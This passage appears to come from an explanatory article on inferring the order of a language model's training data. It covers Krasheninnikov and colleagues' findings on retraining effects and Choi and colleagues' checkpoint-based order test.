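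These traces don't give exact dates. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on one set again, that set moved to the most recent end of the line, and the order of other sets sometimes reversed. Training longer on a set also made it look more recent. The method might reveal that a whole source arrived in the wrong phase of training, but the experiments give no reason to expect it to find two swapped batches.

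A team that has kept its intermediate checkpoints can learn more from them than from either test of the finished model. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the order test from Choi and colleagues could in principle show in which of the example run's 100 segments the model trained on a group of sequences. They tested it on segments of 1,000 steps, and the signal would probably be fainter in shorter ones.
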